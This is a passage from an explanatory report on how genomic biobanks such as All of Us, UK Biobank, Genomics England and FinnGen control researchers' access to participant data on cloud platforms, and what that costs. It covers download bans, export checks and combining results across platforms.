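None of these figures includes new high-performance computers. NIH does not require the outside assessment, so a smaller university in the survey spent about $20,000, enough to process about 4,000 genomes at AnVIL's price of $5 each. A university with one modest project would probably do better on AnVIL. One with dozens of genetics laboratories can spread the cost of compliance over all of them and then compute cheaply for years. The rules therefore give the strongest push toward AnVIL to institutions with little computing of their own, the same ones Schatz and colleagues most hoped it would help.

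A further proposal could make local work harder. In December 2025, NIH published a draft policy on which data from the research it funds need controlled access (NIH, 2025). These include genetic data, personal health data and images of the face or head. Institutions would have to protect such data from the moment they produced them, even if they never put them in a repository. An institution could still share data openly if participants agreed and it judged the risk very low.

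CASC (2026) objected that this seemed to extend all of NIST SP 800-171 to hospitals and laboratories where research and patient care happen side by side. The standard requires staff to escort every visitor, which is impossible in a clinic full of patients. CASC also complained that the standard suits offices better than supercomputers, and that some repositories' instructions don't explain how to fetch data from inside a locked-down system. It warned that researchers who couldn't get the data to a secure system might try to work with the data elsewhere.

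The draft would not require anyone to use a cloud platform. A repository outside NIH could qualify by reviewing requests in advance, checking applicants' identities, restricting access from the listed countries and applying a suitable security standard. It could then send approved researchers a copy of the data. NIH published the comments on the draft in April 2026 as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

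dbGaP itself remains in use. In September 2026 NIH redesigned its public search and study pages, which, according to NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026), help researchers decide whether a study's individual-level data would be useful before they request access.

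## All of Us keeps participant data on its own platform, 2018 to 2026

While NIH was moving dbGaP's datasets to the cloud, it was also building its own biobank, the All of Us Research Program. The program began recruiting volunteers across the United States in May 2018 and aims to enrol at least a million people. Researchers analyse the volunteers' data on a cloud platform called the Researcher Workbench, and none may download participant-level data.

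### A ban with no earlier copies to recall

All of Us opened a beta version of the Workbench in 2020, with records from 224,143 participants. No outside team held a copy yet, so the programme could put the download ban into its terms from the start. It also had no existing users whose methods depended on local files. dbGaP or UK Biobank would have had to impose a ban after thousands of downloads, and then either recall those copies or leave them where they were.

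The programme also started at a better time, because it did not have to invent all the software. Ramirez, Sulieman and colleagues (2020), in *The All of Us Research Program*, a preprint on the first data release, note that the programme built the Workbench on Terra, which AnVIL and BioData Catalyst also used. They explain that the platform was meant to spare researchers the cost of large local computers and to improve security by limiting the number of copies of the data.

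The programme was cautious at first and limited the beta version to American universities and non-profit health research organisations, a narrower group than it had intended. Ramirez and colleagues worried that this might exclude some scientists who study minority health, which would be a serious drawback because the programme recruits mainly from groups that medical research has neglected.

### From institutional agreement to data tier

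Before a researcher can join, their institution has to sign a Data Use and Registration Agreement through an authorised official, such as a director of research. Signing is free, and according to the All of Us Research Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the process takes anywhere from a week to a year. The institution supplies its email domains, so nobody can register from a personal address, and decides whether its researchers may use the more sensitive tier of data. It also names a contact, who receives a monthly list of its users and their projects and can ask the programme to remove someone.

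After that, registration can take as little as two hours, according to the All of Us Research Program. The researcher goes through these steps:

1. Create an account with an institutional email address and two-step login.
2. Prove their identity through Login.gov, a US government service, or the company ID.me, which also handles people without American documents.
3. Complete training in research ethics, data security and the ways a study can stigmatise a group. The University of Hawaii at Manoa Library's *How do I register to access the All of Us Researcher Workbench?* gives the length as 45 to 60 minutes.
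4. Sign the Data User Code of Conduct, which forbids identifying participants or taking their individual records off the platform.
5. Enter the Registered Tier or, with further training and the institution's agreement, the Controlled Tier.

Researchers must renew their access every year.

| Level of access | Who can use it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | Anyone | Totals, with counts rounded up to a multiple of 20 |
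| Registered Tier | Registered researchers | Individual records from surveys, health records, wearable devices and physical measurements |
| Controlled Tier | Registered researchers with extra training, at institutions that have agreed to this tier | Genetic data, fuller demographic details and survey answers that the Registered Tier hides or simplifies |

In the Registered Tier, the programme removes names, free text and any location smaller than a state, except the site that supplied the health record. It also moves dates back by a random number of days, up to a year, and withholds causes of death because someone might match them to a public notice. The Controlled Tier, which has been open since March 2022 according to the All of Us Research Program's *2022Q2R2 v6 Data Characterization Report*, has more precise locations. *Characterizing rurality using the All of Us Research Program data*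 used its three-digit postal codes, which a study comparing rural and urban health would almost certainly need.

### The data passport

Under what it calls a "data passport", All of Us approves a person once, and that person may then start any number of projects that follow the rules. dbGaP's committees approve each project separately, and AnVIL's login passport only carries their approvals.

With the passport, the first researcher at an institution may wait months for the agreement, as many dbGaP users did for their data, but a colleague who joins later can start the same day. No committee has to read every proposal in advance. By February 2024, 680 institutions had signed up and more than 8,900 researchers were working on more than 8,400 projects, according to Healthcare Innovation's *NIH's All of Us Research Program Expanding Diversity of Genomic Data*.

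Researchers don't need the programme's ethics board to review each project, although their own university may require a review. All of Us exempts them because they work only with altered data and never deal with participants. *Subtyping Social Determinants of Health in the "All of Us" Program* connects this exemption to the ban on downloads and the limits on reporting small groups.

Some review happens after research has begun. Researchers must describe each project, and the programme publishes the description with their names and institutions. Any member of the public can request a review. A Resource Access Board, which includes participants and experts in ethics and privacy, handles these requests and carries out routine audits. It can ask for changes or a pause, and in serious cases it can recommend that the programme end the project or disable the researcher's account. Researchers can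 also ask the board to review their own projects, and they may start work before it answers.

This order makes more sense on a closed platform than it would with downloads. If the board objects to a project in its second month, the programme can end the team's access to the data. dbGaP's committees have to be more careful at the start because they release a copy. But even on a closed platform, a team could finish a stigmatising analysis before anyone complained, and the programme does not approve papers, only requiring two weeks' notice of publication.

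### Working in the Workbench

The gout team would need the Controlled Tier because it wants genetic data. It first creates a workspace and describes the project. It then uses the Cohort Builder, a point-and-click tool, to select participants who have gout and others to compare them with. In the Dataset Builder, it picks variables such as age, medicines and laboratory results. It then analyses the resulting tables in a notebook, using Python or R. The team can also use the statistics program SAS without buying a licence.

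The team may install other software if it runs entirely inside the Workbench. It may also bring in outside data after removing anything that identifies a person, but it needs permission from the Resource Access Board to match those data to individual All of Us participants. Because All of Us records cannot leave the platform, the team cannot run a joint analysis with UK Biobank by copying both datasets to its own computers.

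Access to the data is free, but computing and storage are not. Each researcher starts with $300 in credits, which expire. After that, the team needs a Google Cloud account. It can set spending alerts but can't cap a workspace's spending. In 2020, according to Ramirez and colleagues, the standard machine cost $0.27 an hour and storage cost $0.026 per gigabyte per month, or about $26 a month for a terabyte. At those prices, the credits could easily cover a small survey study, but not work on hundreds of thousands of genomes.

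### What may leave, and who looks at it

Researchers may download summary results, but without special approval they may not publish or share any count of fewer than 20 people. A count of 9, for example, becomes 20. The programme recommends making these changes before download so that nobody publishes the original numbers by mistake.

The limit for genetic variants is 40 copies. Each person has at most two copies of a variant, so 40 copies must come from at least 20 people. Researchers also have to prevent readers from working out a smaller number. If a paper reported 500 participants with gout, of whom 492 were over 40, readers could subtract to learn that eight were 40 or younger. The researchers would have to round or hide another figure as well.

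These rules bar researchers from taking screenshots of individual records. They also bar researchers from leaving individual records in code stored on an outside site, which is how UK Biobank records ended up on GitHub. Researchers may not send individual records to an outside AI service such as ChatGPT, even if the service does not keep them, but they may send it summary statistics that they are allowed to publish.

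Nobody inspects an ordinary download before it leaves the platform. The All of Us Research Program's *Egress Alert Policy* describes an automatic system that detects large transfers of data. When an alert is raised, the platform shuts down the researcher's virtual machine, the rented computer they were working on. For a very large transfer, the programme also disables the account. The security team then asks the researcher what happened, whether any data reached a personal device, and what the column headings were. The team can check some of the answers against its logs.

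The system sometimes stops researchers who have done nothing wrong. A long error message or a large table displayed in a notebook can trigger it, even if the researcher has downloaded nothing. The programme advises researchers who are often stopped to split their work into smaller stages.

Researchers need approval to download summary files above the size limit. They describe the file and confirm that it has no participant-level data, and if the programme agrees, they have 48 hours to download it. The approval seems to depend mainly on the researcher's description of the file. All of Us has also been testing a service in which staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which helps run the platform, download very large files on a researcher's behalf for a fee.

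The Workbench is therefore an unchecked-export platform with an alarm for large transfers. The alarm guards against someone trying to take the whole dataset, and shutting down the machine may interrupt the transfer. But a file's size reveals little about its contents. A table of 1,000 participants with ten short columns might take up a tenth of a megabyte, while the gout team's harmless table of several million variants could take up hundreds. For small files, the programme relies on its training, the code of conduct and researchers' fear of losing access.

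### The 2022 demonstration study

In 2022 Ramirez, Sulieman and colleagues published a fuller version of *The All of Us Research Program* in the journal *Patterns*, using records from 315,000 participants. Of these, 78% belonged to groups historically underrepresented in medical research, and 49% reported a race other than White. The team tested whether the data could reproduce results that scientists already trusted. It avoided looking for new results because many of its members were programme insiders, and the programme had promised all researchers an equal chance at discoveries.

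The data were worth checking because the records came from more than 30 healthcare organisations and the programme had altered dates and other details to protect participants. If this had badly distorted the data, familiar patterns would have disappeared. The 2020 preprint describes how the tests worked in the smaller first release.

One test looked at the order in which patients received medicines for type 2 diabetes and depression. The team selected people with at least two recorded diagnoses and three years of prescriptions, then repeated an analysis that other researchers had done on a larger dataset. They found the expected treatment patterns, and also found that White and non-White patients differed in which medicine they received first.

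Another test looked for links between smoking and cancer. The team identified smokers in two ways, from codes in their health records and from a survey question about whether they had ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. It then compared cancer diagnoses in smokers and non-smokers, adjusting for age, sex, race and length of medical record, and checked the results against published reviews. Smokers had higher odds of lung and other respiratory cancers and of bladder cancer. They had lower odds of some skin cancers, as earlier studies had also found. The two ways of identifying smokers gave broadly similar results.

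In the last test, the team calculated a standard score for the risk of heart attack and stroke. As expected, Black participants had higher scores on average than White participants. This result is weaker evidence than the smoking result, because the formula uses different weights for Black patients. Because of gaps in the records, the team could calculate the score for only about 26,000 people in the first release, and for about 6,200 when it used measurements made within a year of enrolment.

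The 2022 study reported success on all three tests with the larger group. *Systematic replication of smoking disease associations using survey responses and EHR data*, by Schlueter, Sulieman and colleagues, later extended the smoking comparison from cancers to all kinds of diseases.

The computing for the 2020 version cost less than $100. Ramirez and colleagues listed the bill:

| Analysis | Writing and testing | One complete run | Total |
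|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Description of the participants | $28.35 | $3.48 | $31.83 |
| Order of medicines | $28.15 | $6.39 | $34.54 |
| Smoking and cancer | $7.00 | $4.20 | $11.20 |
| Heart and stroke risk | $11.71 | $7.20 | $18.91 |
| All four | $75.21 | $21.27 | $96.48 |

Most of the money went on getting the programs to work. This is typical of research, but it is more noticeable when every hour is billed. None of these analyses used genetic data because All of Us had not yet produced any.

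So researchers could do sound epidemiology without a copy of the records, even after the programme had made them less precise. The study is less informative about how well outsiders could use the platform, because some of its authors had built it. The results also do not describe the American population, since All of Us enrols volunteers rather than a representative sample.

### A new Workbench and a larger dataset in 2026

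In June 2025 the health technology company Verily, which helps to run the platform, announced a five-year extension of its work with Vanderbilt. Verily (2025) reported more than 17,000 registered researchers. The next version, Researcher Workbench 2.0, runs on Verily's own platform. Its beta phase began in January 2026, and Controlled Tier data became available on 24 February, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Release of Researcher Workbench 2.0 for CDRv8 Controlled Tier* (2026). The access requirements did not change.

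Researchers had until 30 June 2026 to move their workspaces. The programme then retired the old Workbench and archived any workspaces left behind, according to the All of Us Research Program's *What to expect during the Researcher Workbench Migration*. Researchers could no longer run analyses in an archived workspace, though the programme planned to let them recover it. The new Workbench has better tools for large computations and AI, but it offers only the three most recent versions of the dataset, so scientists can't use it to rerun a study on an older version. Under the download model, they might have kept the old files if their contract allowed it.

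On 30 June the programme also announced its ninth data release, which is available only in the new Workbench. NIH (2026) describes All of Us as the largest database in the world that combines genomes with health records. The release has:

- data from more than 747,000 participants, out of more than 883,000 who have enrolled
- more than 535,000 whole genomes
- nearly 482,000 electronic health records
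- protein measurements from nearly 10,000 people, a new type of data for the programme

The previous release, in February 2025, covered 633,547 participants. The All of Us Research Program's *CDRv9 Data Characterization Report* lists 31,798 participants in the new release who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native. The first release left this group out while the programme consulted tribal leaders. The new release also includes the first data from doctors' notes, covering more than 99,000 people in the Controlled Tier, according to the programme's *Curated Data Repository (CDR) version 9 Release Notes*.

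By then nearly 23,000 researchers had used the data and published more than 1,400 peer-reviewed papers. UK Biobank has more than twelve times as many papers, but it opened eight years earlier and has had genetic data for longer, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the ban on downloads holds research back.

The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world’s largest genomics-and-health database* (2026) reported that the programme's budget was falling by 72% at the time of the release. Researchers without their own copy of the data depend on the programme to keep the platform running, so a cut of that size threatens their work more than it would the work of a laboratory with the files on its own disks.

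### Foreign users and trained AI models

All of Us has dropped the beta version's limits on who may apply. Foreign and commercial researchers can now register if their institution signs the same agreement, although NIH still bars six countries from accessing controlled data. Companies may use the data for commercial research, and the programme claims no rights over the resulting products.

Researchers may train AI models on participant records inside the Workbench, but they may not take them out. NIH forbids researchers to download or distribute generative AI models trained on its controlled-access genetic data. All of Us currently extends the ban to every model trained on participant-level data, while it discusses with NIH and the Department of Health and Human Services where the limit should be. The All of Us Research Program's *Policy Questions* suggests sharing such models with other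 researchers inside the platform. Researchers may take out models trained only on publishable summary data.

The ban addresses the risk that a model has memorised some of its training records, which a reviewer could not detect by looking at the weights. But it also keeps useful work from reaching patients, since a team could train a model that predicts gout and be unable to give it to a hospital. The line between what may and may not leave the platform is also awkward. The gout team may export its variant table, which comes from statistical models fitted to individual records, because each estimate summarises many people, but it may not export a large neural network trained on the same records. The alarm for large transfers can't enforce the ban by itself, because a small model can fit in a small file.

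## UK Biobank builds a platform but keeps downloads, 2019 to 2024

UK Biobank began building its own cloud platform in 2020, the year All of Us opened the Workbench, because it was about to receive data too large to send to researchers. Researchers could still download most of its other data until mid-2024.

### From a DNA chip to whole genomes

The genetic data that UK Biobank released in 2017 came from a chip that reads about 850,000 positions in a participant's DNA. Whole genome sequencing reads all of the DNA, more than 3 billion letters. Exome sequencing falls between the two, reading only the part of the genome, about 2%, that carries instructions for making proteins.

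The Medical Research Council, a British public funder, paid to sequence the first 50,000 whole genomes. The other 450,000 cost about £200 million, according to *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (Borfitz, 2024). Four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) paid half, and government and charity paid the rest, including £50 million from the UK government's research agency. In return, the companies got access to each batch of genomes nine months before other researchers. UK Biobank already described storing and analysing the data as a challenge when it announced the project in September 2019.

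The Wellcome Sanger Institute, one of the two laboratories that did the sequencing, delivered nearly 250,000 genomes in three years, totalling more than 20 petabytes. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so each genome took up about 80 gigabytes. The three billion letters of a genome would fit into less than one gigabyte, but a sequencing machine reads each stretch of DNA many times, and the files keep all the readings.

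UK Biobank raised its storage forecasts as its data grew. In its 2020 tender for a platform, *Managed Informatics Platform for Research Access to Data*, it expected to hold about 15 petabytes within five years. By September 2021 it had 11 petabytes and expected more than 40 by 2025. In mid-2024 it had just over 30.

### How long a download takes

The time to send a file is its size in bits (eight for each byte) divided by the speed of the connection. At a steady gigabit per second, UK Biobank's 30 petabytes would take:

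30 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 / 10⁹ bits per second = 2.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 7.6 years

A table of 500,000 participants with 1,000 fields each, such as age, blood pressure and whether they have had gout, takes up 4 gigabytes at eight bytes per value (500,000 × 1,000 × 8 = 4 × 10⁹ bytes). Downloading it at 1 gigabit per second takes 32 seconds.

| Data | Approximate size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
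|---|---:|---:|
| Table of 500,000 people with 1,000 fields | 4 GB | 32 seconds |
| The same table with 10,000 fields | 40 GB | 5 minutes |
| One participant's whole genome | 80 GB | 11 minutes |
| Chip data for 500,000 people, at two bits per position | 106 GB | 14 minutes |
| All of UK Biobank's data in 2024 | 30 million GB | 7.6 years |

The second row is a rough upper limit for the tables, because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts the collection at about 10,000 variables per volunteer, and some of those are scans or other large files. UK Biobank could keep sending downloads after 2017 because the chip data were small enough to download. If packed tightly, half a million people's genotypes would reach a university in a quarter of an hour.

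A faster connection would shorten the genome download. At 100 gigabits per second, the full 30 petabytes would take four weeks. The university would then have to store the data, which would cost about £535,000 a month at the price UK Biobank quotes for storing researchers' own files on its platform. Rory Collins, who leads UK Biobank, told Proffitt (2020), in *UK Biobank Contracts With DNAnexus, AWS to Build Data Analysis Platform*, that few researchers had enough storage or computing power for data on this scale.

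The size of the sequence data forced UK Biobank to keep them in one place. It made complete sets of genome files hard to copy, but it did not protect the health records or small extracts from the genomes. Someone with access to the genomes could select 1,000 positions of interest for every participant. At one byte per position, the extract would be half a gigabyte and take four seconds to send.

### Wellcome's grant and the contract with DNAnexus

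Wellcome, a British charitable foundation that had helped to set up UK Biobank, paid for the platform. It awarded £20 million on 30 September 2019 (Wellcome grant record, *Provision of a managed informatics platform for accessing the UK Biobank resource*). According to the record, it was "no longer tenable" for researchers to download such large datasets. The grant was to cover five years, after which user charges would have to support the platform.

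UK Biobank was in a hurry because the companies expected their first genomes in 2020, so it asked for an existing product that a supplier could adapt. The supplier had to keep one master copy of the data that nobody could alter, and give each research team a workspace linked to the parts it was allowed to see. Each workspace could belong to only one approved research application. At each login, the platform had to check with UK Biobank that the researcher was still on that application. The tender also provided for researchers to review and analyse the data in a workspace and, "if permitted", download it.

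DNAnexus, an American company that runs cloud software for genetics, won the contract in June 2020. A year earlier it had built a tool for browsing UK Biobank's exome data for the drug company Regeneron. UKAuthority's *UK Biobank signs DNAnexus for informatics platform* reports a value of £2 million on the contract notice, a tenth of Wellcome's grant. Proffitt reported that the contract was for three years, but UK Biobank has since said six. A procurement notice from UK Biobank (2025) fits the longer period, since it gives the expiry date as June 2026, with an extension planned to June 2028.

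The platform runs on Amazon's computers in its London region, so the data stay in the UK even though both companies are American. Amazon pays to store UK Biobank's data. It also promised $1.5 million in computing credits over three years for early-career scientists and scientists in poorer countries.

DNAnexus loaded the first data on 19 November 2020, according to its *Data release versions*. At first, only the four companies that had helped pay for the genomes could use the platform, and they suggested improvements. UK Biobank opened it to all approved researchers on 28 September 2021. The first 200,000 genomes were added in November 2021, and by 30 November 2023 the platform had all 500,000.

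### A project on the UKB-RAP

Suppose the gout team wants to look for rare variants that the DNA chip missed. The application, review and contract are the same as for a download, and the university then pays a fee that depends on how much data the team requested.

Each scientist then opens a DNAnexus account and links it to their UK Biobank account, which can be linked to only one DNAnexus account. One scientist creates a project and selects the approved application. The platform then "dispenses" the data, which takes between 20 minutes and a day, according to DNAnexus' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Survey answers, measurements and health records arrive in a database with one row per participant. Genomes and scans arrive as files in folders.

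DNAnexus identifies each participant by a seven-digit code that differs between applications, so teams on different applications cannot match their records by comparing codes. A scientist can invite into the project only colleagues whom UK Biobank has listed on the same application, and can copy data only into other projects under that application.

The team chooses its participants in the Cohort Browser, which resembles the Cohort Builder at All of Us, and then picks a machine. UK Biobank's *Understanding cloud computing, virtual machines and instances* explains how to read the machines' names. In "mem1_ssd1_v2_x16", for instance, "mem1" means the lowest of three levels of memory, "ssd1" is the type of disk, and "x16" means 16 processors. The team also chooses between an on-demand machine and a cheaper spot machine, which is spare capacity that Amazon can take back during a job.

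The team can write its analysis code in a notebook or in RStudio, a popular program for statistics. It can also bring its own software or use Swiss Army Knife, a ready-made DNAnexus app that many researchers use for genome-wide association studies. The platform rents the machines, runs the job, saves the output in the project and switches the machines off.

Saved files cost money every month, so DNAnexus' *Managing usage and storage costs* advises researchers to consider deleting intermediate files that they could cheaply make again. A team can download its table of variants for a journal, and it can return its results to UK Biobank by sharing the project with a group of the charity's staff. DNAnexus may delete a project that holds only UK Biobank's data after 60 days without a visit. It may delete a project that holds the team's own files if the account that pays for it runs out of money.

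### What an analysis costs

UK Biobank's online calculator prices each part of this work, and the access fee is separate. A gout study might use ten of the 16-processor machines for 20 hours each, keep 100 gigabytes of its own files for six months, and download a one-gigabyte table of results.

| Item | Spot machines | On-demand machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing, 200 machine-hours | £26.88 | £100.48 |
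| Storage, 100 GB for six months | £10.70 | £10.70 |
| Downloading 1 GB of results | £0.05 | £0.05 |
| Total | £37.63 | £111.23 |

New users get £40 of credit, which would pay for the whole study on spot machines. The costs of real projects vary much more. Dylan Williams of University College London studied one gene variant and the risk of Alzheimer's disease for less than £5. Brian Browning's team spent about £14,000 cleaning and organising the whole genomes of all the participants. UK Biobank says around 90% of projects cost less than £1,000. It picked these examples to reassure people worried about cloud bills, but they are consistent with the price list.

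Prices for storage, downloads and the 16-processor machine have risen by about 27% since DNAnexus' *UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform Rate Card* (2021). A university with its own computing cluster can ignore such increases if it also has the data, but UK Biobank's researchers could not hold the whole genomes themselves.

### Two ways in, 2021 to 2024

UK Biobank kept offering downloads after the platform opened to everyone. It has never let researchers download whole genomes, which were available only on the platform, but approved teams could still download most of the other data, including health records, survey answers and scans.

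UK Biobank released the first 50,000 exomes in March 2019, before it had a platform. By June 2021, its contract prohibited researchers from taking exome or whole genome files off the platform.

In 2022, then, the gout team could download a table of diagnoses and blood tests to its university and log in to the platform to study the genomes. It could also analyse the same table on the platform. Within an application, participants had the same codes in both places, so the team could easily match its local records to those on the platform. This was convenient for researchers, and it meant that health records already held in a controlled place could also be on a university's computers.

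UK Biobank had practical reasons to keep downloads alongside the platform. Such platforms mostly served specialists in genetics, and DNAnexus had to extend its tools before other scientists could do all their work there. By 2020 UK Biobank had 19,000 registered researchers, according to its *Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. Many of them had built their programs and habits around local files, and their contracts entitled them to keep the data for three years. An abrupt ban on downloads would have left some of them unable to continue their work, especially those who worked on images.

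These reasons are stronger for existing projects than for new ones. A new team that wanted only a table of health records could have analysed it in a notebook with R or Python, which UK Biobank's tender had required. Researchers at All of Us had been doing epidemiology that way since 2020. UK Biobank could have moved such teams to the platform first and left the imaging researchers until the tools were ready. But it would have had to train and support many more users at once, and in 2024 it still had to negotiate with DNAnexus for enough capacity.

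### What the platform did for scale, access and security

UK Biobank publicly presented the platform mainly as a way to handle more data and let more people use them. In its 2020 announcement, it cited the expense of local storage, faster analysis and the needs of researchers who could not afford large computers. It mentioned security when praising DNAnexus's record with sensitive data. It gave participants a similar explanation in its *2020/2021 Newsletter*, comparing the coming 15 petabytes to more than four times the Netflix catalogue and promising wider access for scientists in poorer countries.

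The platform clearly achieved the first aim. Thousands of scientists could study half a million genomes that almost none of them could have stored.

There is less evidence that the platform widened access. UK Biobank reported more than 1,200 researchers on it soon after the launch and about 7,000 by June 2024. More than 30,000 had registered with UK Biobank by then, so most of them had either used only downloads or stopped using the data. The totals also do not show how many users came from poorer countries. Amazon's credits and the low cost of small analyses surely helped some of those users, but a scientist who needed only a 4-gigabyte table could already work without a large computer.

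By the launch, UK Biobank was stressing security more. In *Innovative Cloud-Based Research Analysis Platform Launched to Increase Scale and Accessibility* (2021), UK Biobank promised "secure and rapid access" and said that the platform "replaces these time-intensive data downloads". But downloads of the health records continued for almost three more years.

The technical controls mostly governed who could access the platform. It checked each user's registration, limited sharing to the approved team and gave each application its own participant codes. UK Biobank later added a second login step after DNAnexus alerted it to suspicious activity. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) admits that in this period the charity concentrated on restricting access to approved researchers and did not try to stop downloads, except of whole genomes.

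Even on the platform, the software blocked only certain original files, and DNAnexus told users that its restrictions "are not comprehensive". The half-gigabyte extract of 1,000 positions would have been a new file, so nobody would have inspected it. In effect, researchers could still download health records and could export genomic extracts unchecked. Cost was no obstacle either, since the platform would charge 20 pence to transfer a 4-gigabyte table at the calculator's current price.

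The participant codes also had a gap, because DNAnexus changed the names of individual genome files for each application but left the identifiers inside some files unchanged. It asked researchers to discard those identifiers.

Even with a single master copy, researchers still had to exclude participants who withdrew from the study. In genome files that combine many participants' variants, DNAnexus marks people who have withdrawn with a code beginning with W so that researchers can leave them out. A project also keeps the version of the data it began with until its team decides to update.

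The platform improved security for whole genomes, because complete sets of files did not end up on university computers around the world. But the number of copies of health records kept growing. In its accounts, UK Biobank reported 2,239 approved applications for data by September 2020, and elsewhere in them just over 2,800 active projects. By the time it ended routine downloads in mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies. By either figure, more than a thousand of these projects must have received their first copy after UK Biobank hired DNAnexus to build the platform.

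## Other biobanks choose closed platforms, and combining cohorts gets harder, 2013 to 2025

While UK Biobank was still sending out health records, other British collections kept theirs on closed platforms. The UK government set up Genomics England in 2013 to sequence 100,000 genomes from NHS patients with cancer or rare diseases. The health department owns the company, which now also adds genomes from routine NHS care if patients agree.

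### Genomics England's Research Environment

Researchers study Genomics England's genomes and patient health records through a virtual desktop on a remote computer with no internet access. UK Biobank's platform let researchers download files they had made, but Genomics England's users have to ask its Airlock team for permission. A committee with experts in medicine, data security and ethics reviews complex requests. It considers whether the file belongs to an approved project and whether the researcher could manage with less detail. For example, researchers may have to replace a precise description of a patient's symptoms with a broader category.

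Rare diseases make these decisions difficult. If only a few patients have a condition, a useful description of it may also identify them. Genomics England decides case by case, and a clinician may publish identifying details if the patient has separately agreed.

Genomics England also forbids users to copy text off the screen by hand. It can suspend researchers who break its rules and ask journals to retract papers that contain prohibited data. After a deliberate breach, it can ban the whole institution, according to its *Data security and you*. A banned user normally has no copy of the data to keep working with, unlike a team that NIH cut off from dbGaP.

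### The Goldacre review and NHS policy

The NHS twice planned to collect family doctors' records from across England and send them to approved users, and both plans met strong opposition. The first, care.data, dates from 2013. The NHS suspended the second in July 2021 amid privacy concerns, and an estimated 1.5 million people opted out. It revived that plan by promising that researchers would see the records only inside a trusted research environment.

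The health secretary had asked Ben Goldacre to review the use of NHS data. Goldacre and Morley (2022) argued in *Better, Broader, Safer* that the NHS relied too much on contracts and on removing names from records. Someone who knows roughly how old a woman is, where she lives and when she had her children, as other parents at the school do, can often find her record and read everything else in it.

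The risk also grows as a dataset covers more of the population. An apparent match in a small sample may be a different person with similar details, but a unique match in a dataset that covers nearly everyone is probably the right person.

With contracts, officials had to decide whether to trust each recipient. This made them slow and cautious, and many projects failed as a result. More users also meant a greater chance that one was dishonest. If one user in a thousand would misuse the data, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one who would (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Goldacre and Morley wrote that "the system must be resilient to untrustworthy users".

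They therefore wanted trusted research environments to become the norm for NHS records. They expected this to speed up approvals, as the data passport does at All of Us.

Goldacre and Morley recommended no more than three national environments. They wanted more than one in case an operator performed badly or abused a monopoly, but each additional environment would duplicate work and create another place where data could leak. They made an exception for patients who had agreed to have their data sent elsewhere. UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed to worldwide sharing, so the recommendation did not clearly require UK Biobank to stop sending copies, even though the argument about re-identification applied to its records too.

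In December 2022 the UK government made secure data environments the default for research on NHS data in England. It promised that exceptions would be "extremely limited" and planned to accredit platforms, partly to limit how many there were. It also told operators that anyone linking NHS records to another dataset should normally do so inside an accredited environment. This makes sense for privacy, but a researcher who needs data from two environments then has to persuade the operator of one to accept records from the other.

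### Our Future Health and FinnGen

Our Future Health adopted the closed model with a manual airlock, and gives each team only the data its study needs. It accepts researchers only from countries whose data protection it considers similar to the UK's, which excludes China. By 2026 the closed platform was normal in Britain. The country had roughly 100 secure environments for health data, which shows how widely the data were spread. These include local and specialised environments, so the total doesn't directly contradict the limit of three national ones.

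FinnGen, a Finnish project that studies genetic data alongside national health records, has a similar system called the Sandbox. An outside company has audited it against Finnish rules on the reuse of health data, according to FinnGen's *Computing environment*. Each partner organisation has its own Sandbox, where running a genome-wide association study costs 3 to 10 euros and users can paste text in but can't copy it out (FinnGen's user guide).

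Administrators inspect each file by hand, which usually takes a few working days. Under FinnGen's *Sandbox download requests*, most results must cover at least five people. Administrators reject nearly all binary files because people can't read them directly, which leaves no way to check them.

All of Us has a higher minimum of 20 people, but nobody there inspects ordinary downloads. FinnGen lets researchers export the frequency of a variant that fewer than five people carry, whereas All of Us normally requires at least 40 copies of a variant before anyone publishes the result. A team combining results from both programmes may therefore have a Finnish result for a rare variant but no American result to compare it with.

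### Combining results from separate platforms

Suppose the gout team has accounts at UK Biobank and All of Us and wants to combine all the participants in one table. Neither platform lets researchers export individual records, so there is no obvious place to build the table. The same problem arises within Britain. *Genetic and health determinants of cancer risk in Bangladeshi and Pakistani individuals* used two closed British collections, Genes & Health and Genomics England, which both allow researchers to export only aggregate results.

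The easiest remedy is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. The team runs the same association study on each platform and exports two tables of variants. For each variant, it then averages the two estimates of b, the effect on the log odds of gout, giving more weight to the more precise one:

b = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1 / SE²

SE is the standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty. The standard error of the combined estimate is 1 / √(w₁ + w₂).

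Suppose the first platform gives an estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04, and the second gives 0.15 with a standard error of 0.05. The p-values are about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.003, so neither reaches the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The weights are 625 and 400, which give a combined estimate of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.031. The combined p-value is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, which meets the threshold.

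Researchers do this routinely. *Meta-analysis of Cannabis Use Identifies Shared Genetic Loci* combined results from UK Biobank and All of Us with this method. Outsiders don't need an account to use FinnGen's results, because it publishes summary statistics from all its analyses. However, the published tables cover only the analyses that FinnGen's own researchers chose to run.

A second remedy is to move one dataset into the other's environment and analyse the records together, if the rules allow it.

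### The 2023 study of blood lipids

Deflaux, Selvaraj and colleagues (2023) tried both remedies on the same data in *Demonstrating paths for unlocking the value of cloud genomics*. The team included senior staff from UK Biobank and All of Us. They wanted to compare the methods rather than make new discoveries, so they chose cholesterol and other blood fats, whose genetics are already well understood.

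All of Us did not let its records leave its platform, so the team had to move the UK Biobank data there. They used 200,643 exomes, the last sequence release that UK Biobank allowed outside its own platform. All of Us supplied 98,622 whole genomes, from which the team used only the regions that the exomes also covered.

Blood fat measurements were available for 190,982 of the UK Biobank participants but only 37,754 in All of Us. UK Biobank had measured its volunteers' blood in a central laboratory, while the All of Us figures came from medical records. The team adjusted the figures for people on cholesterol-lowering drugs. For instance, it divided their LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, by 0.7 to estimate their untreated level.

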